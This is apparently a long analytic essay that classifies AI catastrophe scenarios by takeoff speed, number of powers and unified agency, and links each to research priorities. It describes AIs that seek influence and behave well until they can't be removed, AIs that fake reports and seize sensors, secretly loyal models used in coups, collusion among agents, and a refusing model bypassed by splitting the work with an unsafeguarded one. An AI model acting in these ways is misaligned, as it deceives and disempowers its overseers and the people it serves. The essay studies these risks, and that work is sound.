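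Most people get cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are causing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies use up the resources that people need to survive, and humanity dies out.

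Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it leads to much the same result regardless of which agents carry out the steps. If the managers of one company noticed the danger and slowed down, their customers would go to a faster competitor and total production would hardly change. In the classic story, by contrast, giving the dominant AI a different goal could completely change the outcome.

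Each company in the Production Web acts roughly as though it wants to maximise production in its industry, so the story contains many agents with open-ended goals, not only services in Drexler's sense. But no single agent plans to take over, and nobody needs to have intended the result.

One weakness of the story is that the companies have human owners, who presumably don't want to die. An AI that served them faithfully should warn them and help them stop. So the catastrophe happens only if the AI doesn't serve its owners faithfully, or if the owners can't agree to act together even when they know the danger. Competition makes the second possibility fairly plausible, but a government that could still overrule the companies might be able to force an agreement.

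General ability could also arise from many systems without anyone planning it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "patchwork" route to artificial general intelligence. One AI agent might be good at finding documents, another at analysing data and another at writing software. None of them could run a research project alone, but an agent that could delegate tasks to the others might be able to run one. The network could do more kinds of work as more specialists joined.

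A laboratory that tested each agent separately could conclude that none was dangerously capable and still miss what the network could do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose safeguards for the interactions between agents, such as controlled markets with audits and ways of tracking agents' reputations.

In Drexler's model, a collection of systems can also do things that none of its members can do alone. But he generally imagines developers choosing the components, testing how they work together and controlling what information passes between them. In a patchwork, the agents may belong to different companies and form connections as they need them, so perhaps nobody has the information or authority to inspect the whole network. Drexler's safeguards would be much harder to apply in a patchwork, even though its components could be just as safe.

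## The eight combinations and how likely they are together

Three assumptions that can each be true or false make eight combinations. The classic takeover is one of them, and the Flash Economy, Kokotajlo's slow route to dominance and Sytsma's simulations for RAND each belong to another. Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes two more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people losing their influence over economies and governments without any AI planning it. In the same year, researchers at Forethought warned that a few people could use AI to stage a coup.

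In the table below, a takeoff is fast if it is over before governments can organise a response, which probably means within a year or two. The third column shows whether the AI systems of each pole act together as one agent with its own goals.

| Takeoff | Poles | Unified agents? | Scenario | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | One | Yes | Classic takeover | One AI improves itself until nobody can stop it, and has a goal nobody chose |
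| Fast | One | No | AI-enabled coup | A few people seize power with obedient AI systems |
| Fast | Several | Yes | Flash Economy | Competing AI-run businesses use up what people need to live |
| Fast | Several | No | None worked out | Perhaps a war between governments with rapidly improving AI tools |
| Slow | One | Yes | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | One AI gradually pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else |
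| Slow | One | No | Sytsma's dominant economy | One country outgrows the rest, and nobody outside can correct its rulers |
| Slow | Several | Yes | *What failure looks like*, Part II | AIs that want influence behave well until people can no longer remove them |
| Slow | Several | No | Gradual disempowerment, and Part I of Christiano's post | Economies and governments stop needing people |

Two of the eight combinations lack a detailed catastrophe scenario. Nobody seems to have written one for a fast takeoff with several powers and no unified agents, though it isn't hard to imagine. Two governments might have obedient AI tools that improve every week, and one might attack because it expects to be helpless by the end of the month. The other combination is Sytsma's dominant economy, which would lead to catastrophe only if something else went wrong, such as a coup in the dominant country.

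Some scenarios could go in more than one row. A coup doesn't require a fast takeoff, for example, and Christiano doesn't say whether any of the AIs in Part II could overrule the others.

### Getting what can be measured

Christiano thinks AI catastrophe probably won't involve a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. Part I of his post starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is unreliable for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Machine learning is therefore much more helpful for persuading Bob than for helping him decide.

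The same problem arises in most institutions. Police are supposed to prevent crime, but reported crimes are easier to count. An AI that aims to reduce complaints might start by solving more cases and end up hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies would profit by manipulating their customers, and advisers would merely convince investors who wanted to improve the world that they were doing so.

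For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complicated, people rely on AI to find better measures too, and developers have to train that AI on something they can measure. Countries that slow down fall behind. Many people get richer in the meantime, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared the result to having 100 billion employees who do all the work. By then it is too late to change course, because the employees are together much more powerful than people and almost none of them want to go back.

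Part II is about AIs that seek influence. Developers train a huge number of systems and keep the ones that perform well. An AI that sought influence would also perform well, since being useful is a good way to get more responsibility.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. Many goals could lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve systems a little at a time, so an AI might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

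These AIs cooperate as long as people could recover from their failure. Once society depends on AI too heavily to recover, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could start a chain of failures. A few systems break down, which puts others in situations their training didn't cover. The influence-seeking ones stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. This could also happen quietly, for example when military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

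In Part I, each AI could be pursuing the measure its developers chose, with nothing to make the systems act together, while in Part II some AIs have lasting goals that nobody gave them. Christiano expects the problems in Part I to continue during Part II, and he acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a badly chosen measure or from an AI that no longer aims at the measure.

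### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Voters and customers influence these systems deliberately, but the need for human workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

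The economy could still grow quickly, and people might get richer while losing any say in what the economy was for. In a worse version, AI systems outbid humans for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities.

Governments funded by oil revenue often depend less on their citizens than governments funded by taxes on citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. It would also have less to fear from its soldiers and police, who can currently refuse an order or let someone else overthrow the government.

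Culture depends on people too. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves might not need human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example of a pattern that AI systems can pass on: Sydney, the hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Stories about Sydney spread online and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave the same way.

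When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to keep it elsewhere. If a government shares out the profits from AI, people depend on the government for income just as it stops depending on them for taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying. Restrictions on AI might help, but a country that adopted them could fall behind countries that didn't.

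This could happen without any AI seeking power. Each system could do exactly what its user asked while companies and governments handed over more work because AI was cheaper. Aligning every AI with its developers' intentions therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, although they suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting AI's role in important decisions.

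One might object that people would own the AI companies and could use the profits to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument that ownership isn't enough during rapid growth, because the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. This example shows that owners can lose power to other people, but it is less clear that they would lose it to AI systems that follow instructions.

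Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this scenario because its feedback always makes things worse. New technologies often provoke opposition that changes how people use them. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might start a major social conflict before AI could do so. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

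Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. But this applies mainly to a late stage, when AI already does much of the policing. Earlier, workers and voters still have most of their power, and it is hard to believe they would all give it up quietly. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

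### Seizing power with obedient AI

In an AI-enabled coup, by contrast, somebody wants power from the start. Coups have always needed helpers, and a general who orders troops to occupy parliament will fail if the troops stay in their barracks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could remove the need for helpers, even in established democracies.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal, so that military robots pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deploys them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers and plan their rise to power.

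The AI systems don't need any goals of their own for this. They could be thousands of different programs, with people deciding what each one does. Making AI obedient could even help the plotters, who could then rely on it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommended checking models for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

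A coup leaves only one pole in the world if the country could already overrule all the others or becomes able to afterwards. If an army officer used AI to take over a country with little computing power, the number of poles would probably stay the same.

Speed matters most when the plotters rely on exclusive access to AI. If software became a thousand times more efficient within a year inside one company, a few executives might have abilities that the courts, police and rival companies had never seen. In a slower takeoff, their opponents would probably have AI nearly as good. A leader could still replace officials and soldiers with AI over many years. Hadshar has since warned that growing inequality and damage to people's understanding of events could also concentrate power gradually.

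A participant in an online discussion of the Forethought report thought that such a coup would also make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use other people to check it. If the AI had its own goals, it might take control of the country from the plotters after the coup.

### What an existing classification leaves out

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin classified seven AI takeover scenarios by speed, the number of AI systems that take over, and the kind of misalignment. They called misalignment "outer" if developers train an AI towards the wrong objective and the AI pursues it, and "inner" if the AI learns some other goal during training.

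| Scenario | Speed | AI systems taking over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's story of AIs that make things look good | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
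| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

In the story about making things look good, one AI runs a factory and another audits it, and together they report revenue that doesn't exist. People patch each failure of this kind. Eventually the AIs find it easier to control the cameras and other sensors than to produce the results people want, so they seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who could interfere.

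Clarke and Martin used "fast" to mean a sudden jump in AI capabilities over a very short period, much larger than past progress would suggest. They also counted AI systems rather than powers, so their categories don't quite match the eight in the table.

More importantly, agency doesn't vary in their classification. All seven scenarios involve highly agentic AI systems, and Clarke and Martin thought it implausible that non-agentic systems, which would be worse than people at planning, could take control of the future. That seems reasonable for a takeover, which they defined as AI systems with undesirable goals making the most consequential decisions about the future. But this restriction leaves half of the eight combinations empty if "no unified agents" means that the AIs have no goals of their own. (Part I of Christiano's post is an awkward case. Clarke and Martin treated its systems as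 agents, but millions of agents pursuing different measures don't make one unified agent.)

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford their basic needs. It classifies the polarity of this risk as "multi-agent", which describes the number of AI systems rather than the number of powers.

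In a follow-up, Martin pointed out that slow scenarios need assumptions that fast ones don't. Nobody has time to respond to a fast takeover, but people have years to notice the danger in a slow one, so a slow scenario needs a reason why they keep deploying the AI. The reason is usually competition. The Production Web needs especially strong competition because its companies continue despite obvious signs that people are losing control.

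The AIs in most slow scenarios don't have to be as capable as the classic AI, which starts with almost nothing and must defeat the whole world. AIs that already run factories and control drones start from a much better position. In Part I, they don't have to defeat anybody because people keep giving them more control. So a person who rejects a fast takeoff removes one demanding assumption but may need to add another about how badly people respond.

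### Multiplying the probabilities

All eight combinations are possible, so the assumptions are logically independent, meaning that each can be true or false whatever the others are. They may still be statistically dependent, because learning that one is true could change the probabilities of the others.

There are good reasons to expect the assumptions to be somewhat correlated. Christiano thinks broad deployment of AI becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. If takeoff is fast enough, the future he expects starts to resemble the classic story, with much the same problems arising inside one laboratory. Martin also expects a faster takeoff to make a multipolar outcome less likely.

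An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.3, the probability of one pole given a fast takeoff is 0.6, and the probability of unified agency given both is 0.7. The probability of all three is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126,

or about 13 percent. Now suppose that somebody instead takes the overall probabilities of the three assumptions, say 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and multiplies them as though they were independent. The answer is

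0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6 percent.

Both sets of numbers can describe the same beliefs. One pole could be 60 percent likely after a fast takeoff and about 31 percent likely after a slow one, which makes it 40 percent likely overall. In that case, 13 percent is the right answer, and ignoring the correlations gives less than half that.

But at 13 percent, the classic bundle would be about as likely as the average of the eight combinations, which is 12.5 percent. With these numbers, a slow takeoff with several poles has a probability of 48 percent, almost four times as much. Even much stronger correlations couldn't raise the bundle above 30 percent, because that is the probability of a fast takeoff, which the bundle includes.

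The correlations also affect how much somebody should change their mind about the full bundle when they learn more about one assumption. If somebody became certain that takeoff would be fast, their probability for the full bundle would rise from 13 to 42 percent. If the assumptions were independent, it would rise only from 6 to 20 percent.

A minority of possible futures could still account for most of the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bundle leads to catastrophe half the time and the other combinations do so 5 percent of the time. The bundle then contributes about 6.3 percentage points to the total risk and everything else contributes 4.4. Somebody with these beliefs could reasonably spend most of their time on the bundle while expecting it not to happen. The specialists surveyed by Clarke and colleagues in 2020 seem to have disagreed, since they gave the superintelligence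 scenario only about a sixth of the probability even assuming a catastrophe.

### Whether the alternatives last

Someone who believes the classic story might accept these numbers but argue that the other combinations are only stages on the way to it. If they all eventually lead to a single dominant agent, their initial probabilities matter much less.

A slow takeoff can end quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how AI would modestly accelerate AI development before it could do so dramatically. People might therefore live through several years of gradual progress and then a very fast final stage. Similarly, according to the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a project that gains a decisive strategic advantage without a large lead in AI could probably use its position to get far ahead in AI soon afterwards.

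Several powers could also become one if one attacked the others or if their AIs merged, as in *AI 2027*. AI systems that begin as tools may become agents. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can end up acting as a general agent. The leaders of a coup might lose control of their AI, and a world like the one in Part I of Christiano's post could suddenly turn into the one in Part II.

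This is a good argument for taking the classic outcome seriously even if the classic route is unlikely. If half of the 87 percent of cases outside the classic bundle eventually ended with one dominant agent, about 56 percent of all cases would end that way, although only 13 percent began with the full bundle.

However, each of these changes needs its own argument. Rival powers might fortify themselves or make a lasting agreement, and a company's AIs could split into groups with different goals after its managers lost control. The stages before the final one can also matter. If people first lose their influence because economies and governments no longer need them, a single AI that takes over ten years later didn't cause that loss. An effort to prevent the catastrophe would have to begin before that AI existed.

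### A case for danger without the full bundle

Carlsmith's argument needs fewer assumptions. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He argues that companies may have reasons to build and deploy such systems, that aligning them may be difficult, and that some misaligned ones may seek power. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it, the power-seeking has to disempower humanity "in aggregate". Many systems could therefore do this together, even if none could do it alone.

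Martin at first thought Carlsmith's argument didn't apply to the classic scenario, because a sudden takeover would leave no time for the warnings and corrections that Carlsmith discusses. Rohin Shah replied that not assuming a fast takeoff is different from assuming a slow one. Carlsmith agreed. He had meant the analysis to cover fast and slow takeoffs, one power or several, and outer and inner misalignment, as long as the AI systems end up seeking power and this causes an existential catastrophe. He wrote it partly to answer people who thought everything would be fine unless something like the classic scenario happened.

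Proving that takeoff will be slow, or that several powers will remain, wouldn't be enough to refute Carlsmith's argument. It might change the probability that people notice a problem in time, but misaligned AIs could still seek power. Evidence that AI systems don't form plans or pursue goals would challenge his argument much more seriously. That evidence would do less to rule out a coup, in which people supply the goals, or gradual disempowerment, which doesn't need any AI to seek power.

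## Which research questions depend on which assumption

Carlsmith's argument gives people who don't believe the classic story a reason to work on AI safety, but not a way to choose what to work on. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Addison (2021) raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. Addison had believed for years in a "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", where the priorities had seemed fairly clear. Somebody had to get the leading laboratories to care about safety, and researchers had to solve the alignment problem as rigorously as possible because there would be only one attempt.

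By August 2021, Addison was half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and leave power divided among several actors, and was much less sure what to do. Rigour seemed less necessary if people could try more than once. But laboratories looked harder to persuade to invest in safety, because they would have more money at stake. If safety added 10 percent to costs, a small laboratory might agree to pay, but the head of a trillion-dollar company probably wouldn't. One reader thought small accidents might make laboratories easier to persuade, since a slow takeoff would give customers and regulators time to react to them.

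Steven Byrnes, who declared his work as an alignment researcher as a conflict of interest, replied that alignment research was a top priority in both worlds. Waiting until takeoff begins is safe only if takeoff lasts longer than it takes to solve the problem and persuade everyone to use the solution. Byrnes thought 100 years would be long enough. Ten years might be, if somebody immediately found a solution that was cheap and easy to understand, but he thought it much more likely that researchers would need to start before takeoff.

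Addison had always thought technical work mattered, but expected the most useful work to shift from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, towards neural networks. Byrnes wasn't sure why, and suggested that Addison might be "mentally lumping together" a slow takeoff with several powers, general AI built from today's kind of neural networks, and general AI arriving soon. He agreed that work on neural networks looks better if general AI will use them and arrive soon. But a slow takeoff with several powers could also begin in 2090, with AI of a completely different design.

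Addison may have replaced one bundle of assumptions with another. Because the assumptions were bundled, when Addison began to doubt that takeoff would be fast, the whole list of priorities came into question, including items that would have made sense at any speed. A single forum thread can't show how common such bundling is.

### Speed and the chance to correct mistakes

Takeoff speed matters to a researcher mainly because it limits how many times people can fail and try again. In a ten-year takeoff, a laboratory could test a safety method on a weak model, fix the problems it found, and test the new version on the next model. In a three-week takeoff, the method would have to work by the time takeoff began.

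Testing also requires a weaker system that resembles the dangerous one, and whether anybody has one depends on whether progress is continuous rather than on how fast it is. If progress is continuous but very steep, the intermediate systems exist but nobody has time to study them. If there is a jump followed by a slow takeoff, researchers have plenty of time, but only after the new kind of system has arrived. A project that tests its methods on today's models therefore assumes both that there will be time to use the results and that no jump will make them irrelevant.

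Tests can mislead even when there is time to run them. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction, and warn that methods that work only on weaker AI could give a false sense of security. For example, switching off a faulty machine stops being a good strategy once the machine distributes the country's food or can plan to prevent the shutdown.

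Some research suits a slow takeoff. For example, Hägele and colleagues measured how errors change as models get larger, and these measurements are much more useful if somebody can repeat them every year and notice when a trend breaks.

Agent foundations researchers try to prove what any agent of a certain kind would do, without having to build one first. Such a proof would be most valuable in a fast takeoff, when there is no chance to learn from mistakes. It would still be useful in a slow one, but researchers would have to weigh it against easier methods that they could test.

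Byrnes described a project whose deadline depends on when general AI arrives, not on takeoff speed. He counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to general AI, and he wanted alignment researchers to work out which was the most promising for safety so that people could speed it up relative to the others. This has to happen long before any of the programmes succeeds, because nobody could stop people from using and improving powerful code that was already public. Even if takeoff then lasted thirty years, it would be too late to choose a different programme.

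### Polarity and whose behaviour to study

If a single power will dominate, the most important questions are what it wants, who controls it, and whether anybody could correct it. Davidson et al.'s proposal to check models for secret loyalties addresses this kind of question. If several powers remain, the result could be terrible even if each has reasonable aims, because they might fight, threaten one another, or cut corners to keep up.

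Critch and Krueger organise research by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems carry it out. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough to act like one.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or institution | Does the system do what its owner wants? | Do the systems together do what their owner wants? |
| Several people or institutions | Who decides when the owners disagree? | What happens when different owners' systems meet? |

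They observe that most of the technical work relevant to catastrophe has dealt with one person and one AI system. This is understandable, since getting an AI to do what even one person wants is still difficult. But they don't expect the world to stay in that situation for long. Outsiders would want a share in any very powerful system, and its creators might disagree about what to do with it, particularly if they hadn't expected to succeed. The creators could also sell copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own.

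The last two reasons are weaker if a fast takeoff leaves one company able to stop everybody else. But the creators could still fall out, so even a researcher who is sure that one project will win has some reason to study the bottom left corner.

Critch and Krueger also point out that progress on the simplest problem can cause harm. If a laboratory learns how to make an AI serve its user faithfully, it might quickly sell the AI to a million users with conflicting interests before anyone has studied how the million copies will affect each other. People might manage this well, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, or badly, as in May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger don't predict which is more likely, but they think researchers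 should prepare for the worse case. The ozone example is encouraging only if takeoff is slow, because a three-year takeoff would end long before a response that took 14 years.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, concentrate on the problems that arise only when there are several AI systems. They leave out the alignment of a single system, and point out that aligning every AI with its owner won't prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. They describe three kinds of failure:

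- miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together;
- conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none;
- collusion, in which agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

In one experiment on miscoordination, one language model was trained on American driving rules, which in the setup required drivers to make way for an ambulance by moving right, and another on Indian rules, which required moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model was following its own rules correctly. The experiment used old models with deliberately incompatible instructions, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads. But it clearly shows a failure that testing either model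 alone would not reveal.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could become worse, because a more capable agent may be better at exploiting others or hiding an agreement. Conflict and collusion are therefore better subjects for somebody who wants their work to matter during a takeoff. Researchers are already working on collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, is about auditing groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate on a task.

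Another programme studies how AIs could make promises that others can rely on. Such promises might allow rival powers to disarm, or to divide resources without a war. But the same ability would also make an AI's threats more believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Dead Hand, an automatic system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It was meant to deter attacks, but there would have been little chance to stop it after a false alarm. Research on promises between powers would lose most of its purpose in a world with one pole, although the dominant power might still need ways to make its promises to citizens believable.

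Some multi-agent research doesn't depend on polarity. Two self-driving cars can block an ambulance even under a world government, and a single company's agents can collude against its managers. Unlike bargaining over territory, these problems require several AI systems but not several powers. A researcher who justifies studying traffic by saying the world will be multipolar is relying on an assumption the project doesn't need.

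The results of this research might change how many very powerful AIs people want. Critch and Krueger suggest that if the relationships between such AIs prove too complicated to make safe, researchers could advise building at most one. Several systems might keep each other in check if their relationships are manageable.

### Agency and what counts as the system

If a dominant power's AIs act together as one agent, it makes sense to ask what goal that agent has and how training produced it. Research on learning people's preferences depends on this assumption of a single agent, because it aims to give a system the right goal. Much of the work on looking inside a model for signs of its goals depends on the same assumption.

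If the systems share no goal, a researcher could examine each one correctly and still miss the danger, as in the patchwork of agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites. A single termite may be unable to build a mound and has no plan for one, but anyone predicting what the colony will do should assume it will build one. Similarly, separate AI systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making new ones could together design dangerous chemicals.

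The evidence is better for abilities of this kind than for goals. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who asked AI models to write code with security flaws. Claude 3 Opus was skilled but tended to refuse, while a version of Llama 2 without its safeguards complied but was less skilled. Each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, but the pair succeeded 43 percent of the time when the experimenters divided the work between them. So testing models separately can greatly underestimate what somebody could do with both, although the harmful goal in this experiment came from the people dividing up the work.

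In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had clearly formed a larger agent with its own goals. They could offer only hypothetical examples, such as moderation programs on a social network that each filter out unpopular posts and together shift users' political views. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to forming such an agent, but most of them mainly sought help with their own tests.

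It can be a mistake to treat many systems as one agent, even when they have exactly the same goal. Critch and Krueger suggest studying such groups with a mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, several decision-makers each see part of the situation and choose their own actions, but all receive the same reward. For example, two delivery robots might both score a point when every parcel has arrived, but because each sees only its own street, both can still go to the same house. Describing the pair as a single agent would hide the problem the researcher is trying to solve, which is how to divide the work.

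The assumption of unified agency also affects which tools are useful. Methods for finding a goal inside one neural network may not work when the goal exists only in the interaction of many networks. Hammond and colleagues suggest extending formal tests for goals to "causal games", which map how several decision-makers' choices affect each other and the outcome. Researchers who expect AI services rather than unified agents would have more use for methods like these than for a better understanding of any one model.

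### Work that helps either way

Some work is useful whichever assumptions hold. Byrnes's main example was lowering the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and computing power needed to make an AI safe as well as capable.

In a fast takeoff with one winner, some projects will accept the alignment tax, the extra time and computing power needed to make a system safe, and others won't. The lower the tax, the more likely a project that accepts it is to win. In a slow takeoff with several powers, every company has to decide year after year whether to accept it, while its competitors watch. If safety requires 1 percent more training time, perhaps all of them will agree, partly because they want to keep control of their products and avoid lawsuits. If it requires a hundred times as much computing power and three extra years of testing, most will probably refuse.

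The argument doesn't depend much on unified agency either. A company that runs thousands of separate services also needs to test them and check how they work together, and it is more likely to do so if this is cheap.

Byrnes thought the tax might also explain Addison's doubts about agent foundations. If that research could only produce a very expensive way to build safe AI, it would be almost useless in a competitive world. In a fast takeoff it would have a small chance of mattering, because a careful project might be far enough ahead to afford the method. But Byrnes doubted that people working on agent foundations would agree that an expensive method was the best they could hope for.

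Research on understanding AI systems is also useful under all the assumptions. In a fast takeoff, it might reveal a dangerous goal before anyone switches the system on. If there are several powers, it could help them check whether an agreement is working. If there are many services, it could let people read the messages the services send one another. Critch and Krueger propose research on keeping such messages understandable, though they worry that training systems to satisfy human readers could produce messages that are reassuring instead of accurate.

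A safety method that is useful in every case can still do harm in some. Critch and Krueger note that a company may be more willing to release a powerful AI if it has a way to control the system, which could make a race more dangerous. A method that makes AI obedient using few resources would also help somebody planning a coup. These are reasons to consider who will use a method first, but they don't seem strong enough to justify preferring safety methods that take more resources.

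### How students inherit assumptions

A student who trains AI models will sometimes get results that don't fit the supervisor's view of the world, but in theoretical work this may never happen. Suppose a supervisor asks under what conditions an agent that rewrites itself will keep its utility function. This question already contains the classic story, even though it sounds neutral. Talking about "an agent" with "its utility function" assumes unified agency. If the problem mentions nobody else who could influence the agent, it leaves out rival powers. If the student has to find a proof before the agent makes its first change, there is no chance to learn from a failed attempt.

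The student might then spend three years proving a correct and interesting theorem. Reviewers would check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not whether future AI will satisfy them. The supervisor may have chosen the premises years earlier as a simplification, but the student receives only the finished problem and could easily come to think the premises describe future AI.

There is little direct evidence that this happens, and there seems to be no systematic study of students, supervisors or course reading lists that would show how often beliefs about takeoff pass from one person to another in this way. Some indirect evidence comes from what the field has chosen to study. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that people working on AI safety had "sensibly focused" on fast takeoffs and gave much of their attention to self-improving AI.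 Critch and Krueger similarly found that technical research concentrated on cases with one person and one system. Both observations are consistent with newcomers inheriting the assumptions as a bundle, but they would also be true if every newcomer had considered the alternatives and made the same choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the research problem of "tiling agents" to readers of the forum LessWrong in June 2013, and Nate Soares published a guide to the tiling agents paper that December. The wiki page *Tiling Agents* lists both, along with a call for collaborators that Abram Demski published in November 2024. People had been recruiting each other to work on this problem for more than a decade, long enough that someone could take it up without having heard the original reasons for it.

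A commenter on Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* questioned the assumption that an AI will improve every part of itself until it is superintelligent. The commenter accepted that the research mattered for such an AI, but was more excited about a case in which one level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very powerful, because it might be easier to prove that AI safe. A student should be able to question a supervisor's assumptions in the same way before joining a project.

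A supervisor and student could start by separately writing down what would have to be true for the project to matter. If the supervisor writes "nothing, it's a toy problem" and the student writes "AI will take off in a few weeks", they can discuss the difference. They can then reverse the assumptions one at a time and see how each change affects the research question.

### Reversing the assumptions in one project

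Designing a self-improving agent that preserves its goals is a good test case because it is close to the centre of the classic story. The usual reason to expect an agent to preserve its goals is that a future version is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument and looked for cases where it fails.

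Suppose an AI gets one point for each patient it cures and expects to cure 100 this year. It could rewrite its goal so that it gets 1,000 points for doing nothing. If it judges this plan by the new goal, it makes the change, because 1,000 is more than 100. If it judges the plan by its current goal, it rejects it, because doing nothing cures nobody and scores 0. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current goal.

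Their proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers agents that make mistakes. It finds that incomplete knowledge doesn't make the agent's goals drift, but that imperfect choices can lead to an exponential loss of alignment as the agent keeps modifying itself.

Tiling research studies when an agent would trust its successor enough to build it. An agent "tiles" if its important properties repeat from one version to the next, like the pattern on a tiled floor. Early work considered agents that act only when they can prove an action is acceptable, and it ran into an obstacle.

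1. The agent wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.
2. It can't check every action in advance, because the successor will face situations that it can't foresee.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves from these axioms is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent system of this kind can't give such a guarantee about itself. It can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

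The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead study agents that avoid the obstacle by reasoning with probabilities. They sketch first results for agents that maximise expected utility by choosing a policy in advance rather than reconsidering it each time they learn something. Interest in the problem continues, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites both the original tiling paper and Everitt and colleagues.

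**If takeoff is slow**, developers can run trials. They could let a weak agent rewrite itself, compare its behaviour before and after, and restore the old version if something had changed. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's effort goes towards the wrong aim, and that each rewrite multiplies this share by 1.5. After ten rewrites the share is 58 percent. If people check and repair the agent after every second rewrite, the share never exceeds 2.25 percent. Researchers would then look for ways to measure changes in goals instead of trying to prove that they won't happen. A proof would still be valuable if the changes were too small to see, or if the agent behaved well only during the checks.

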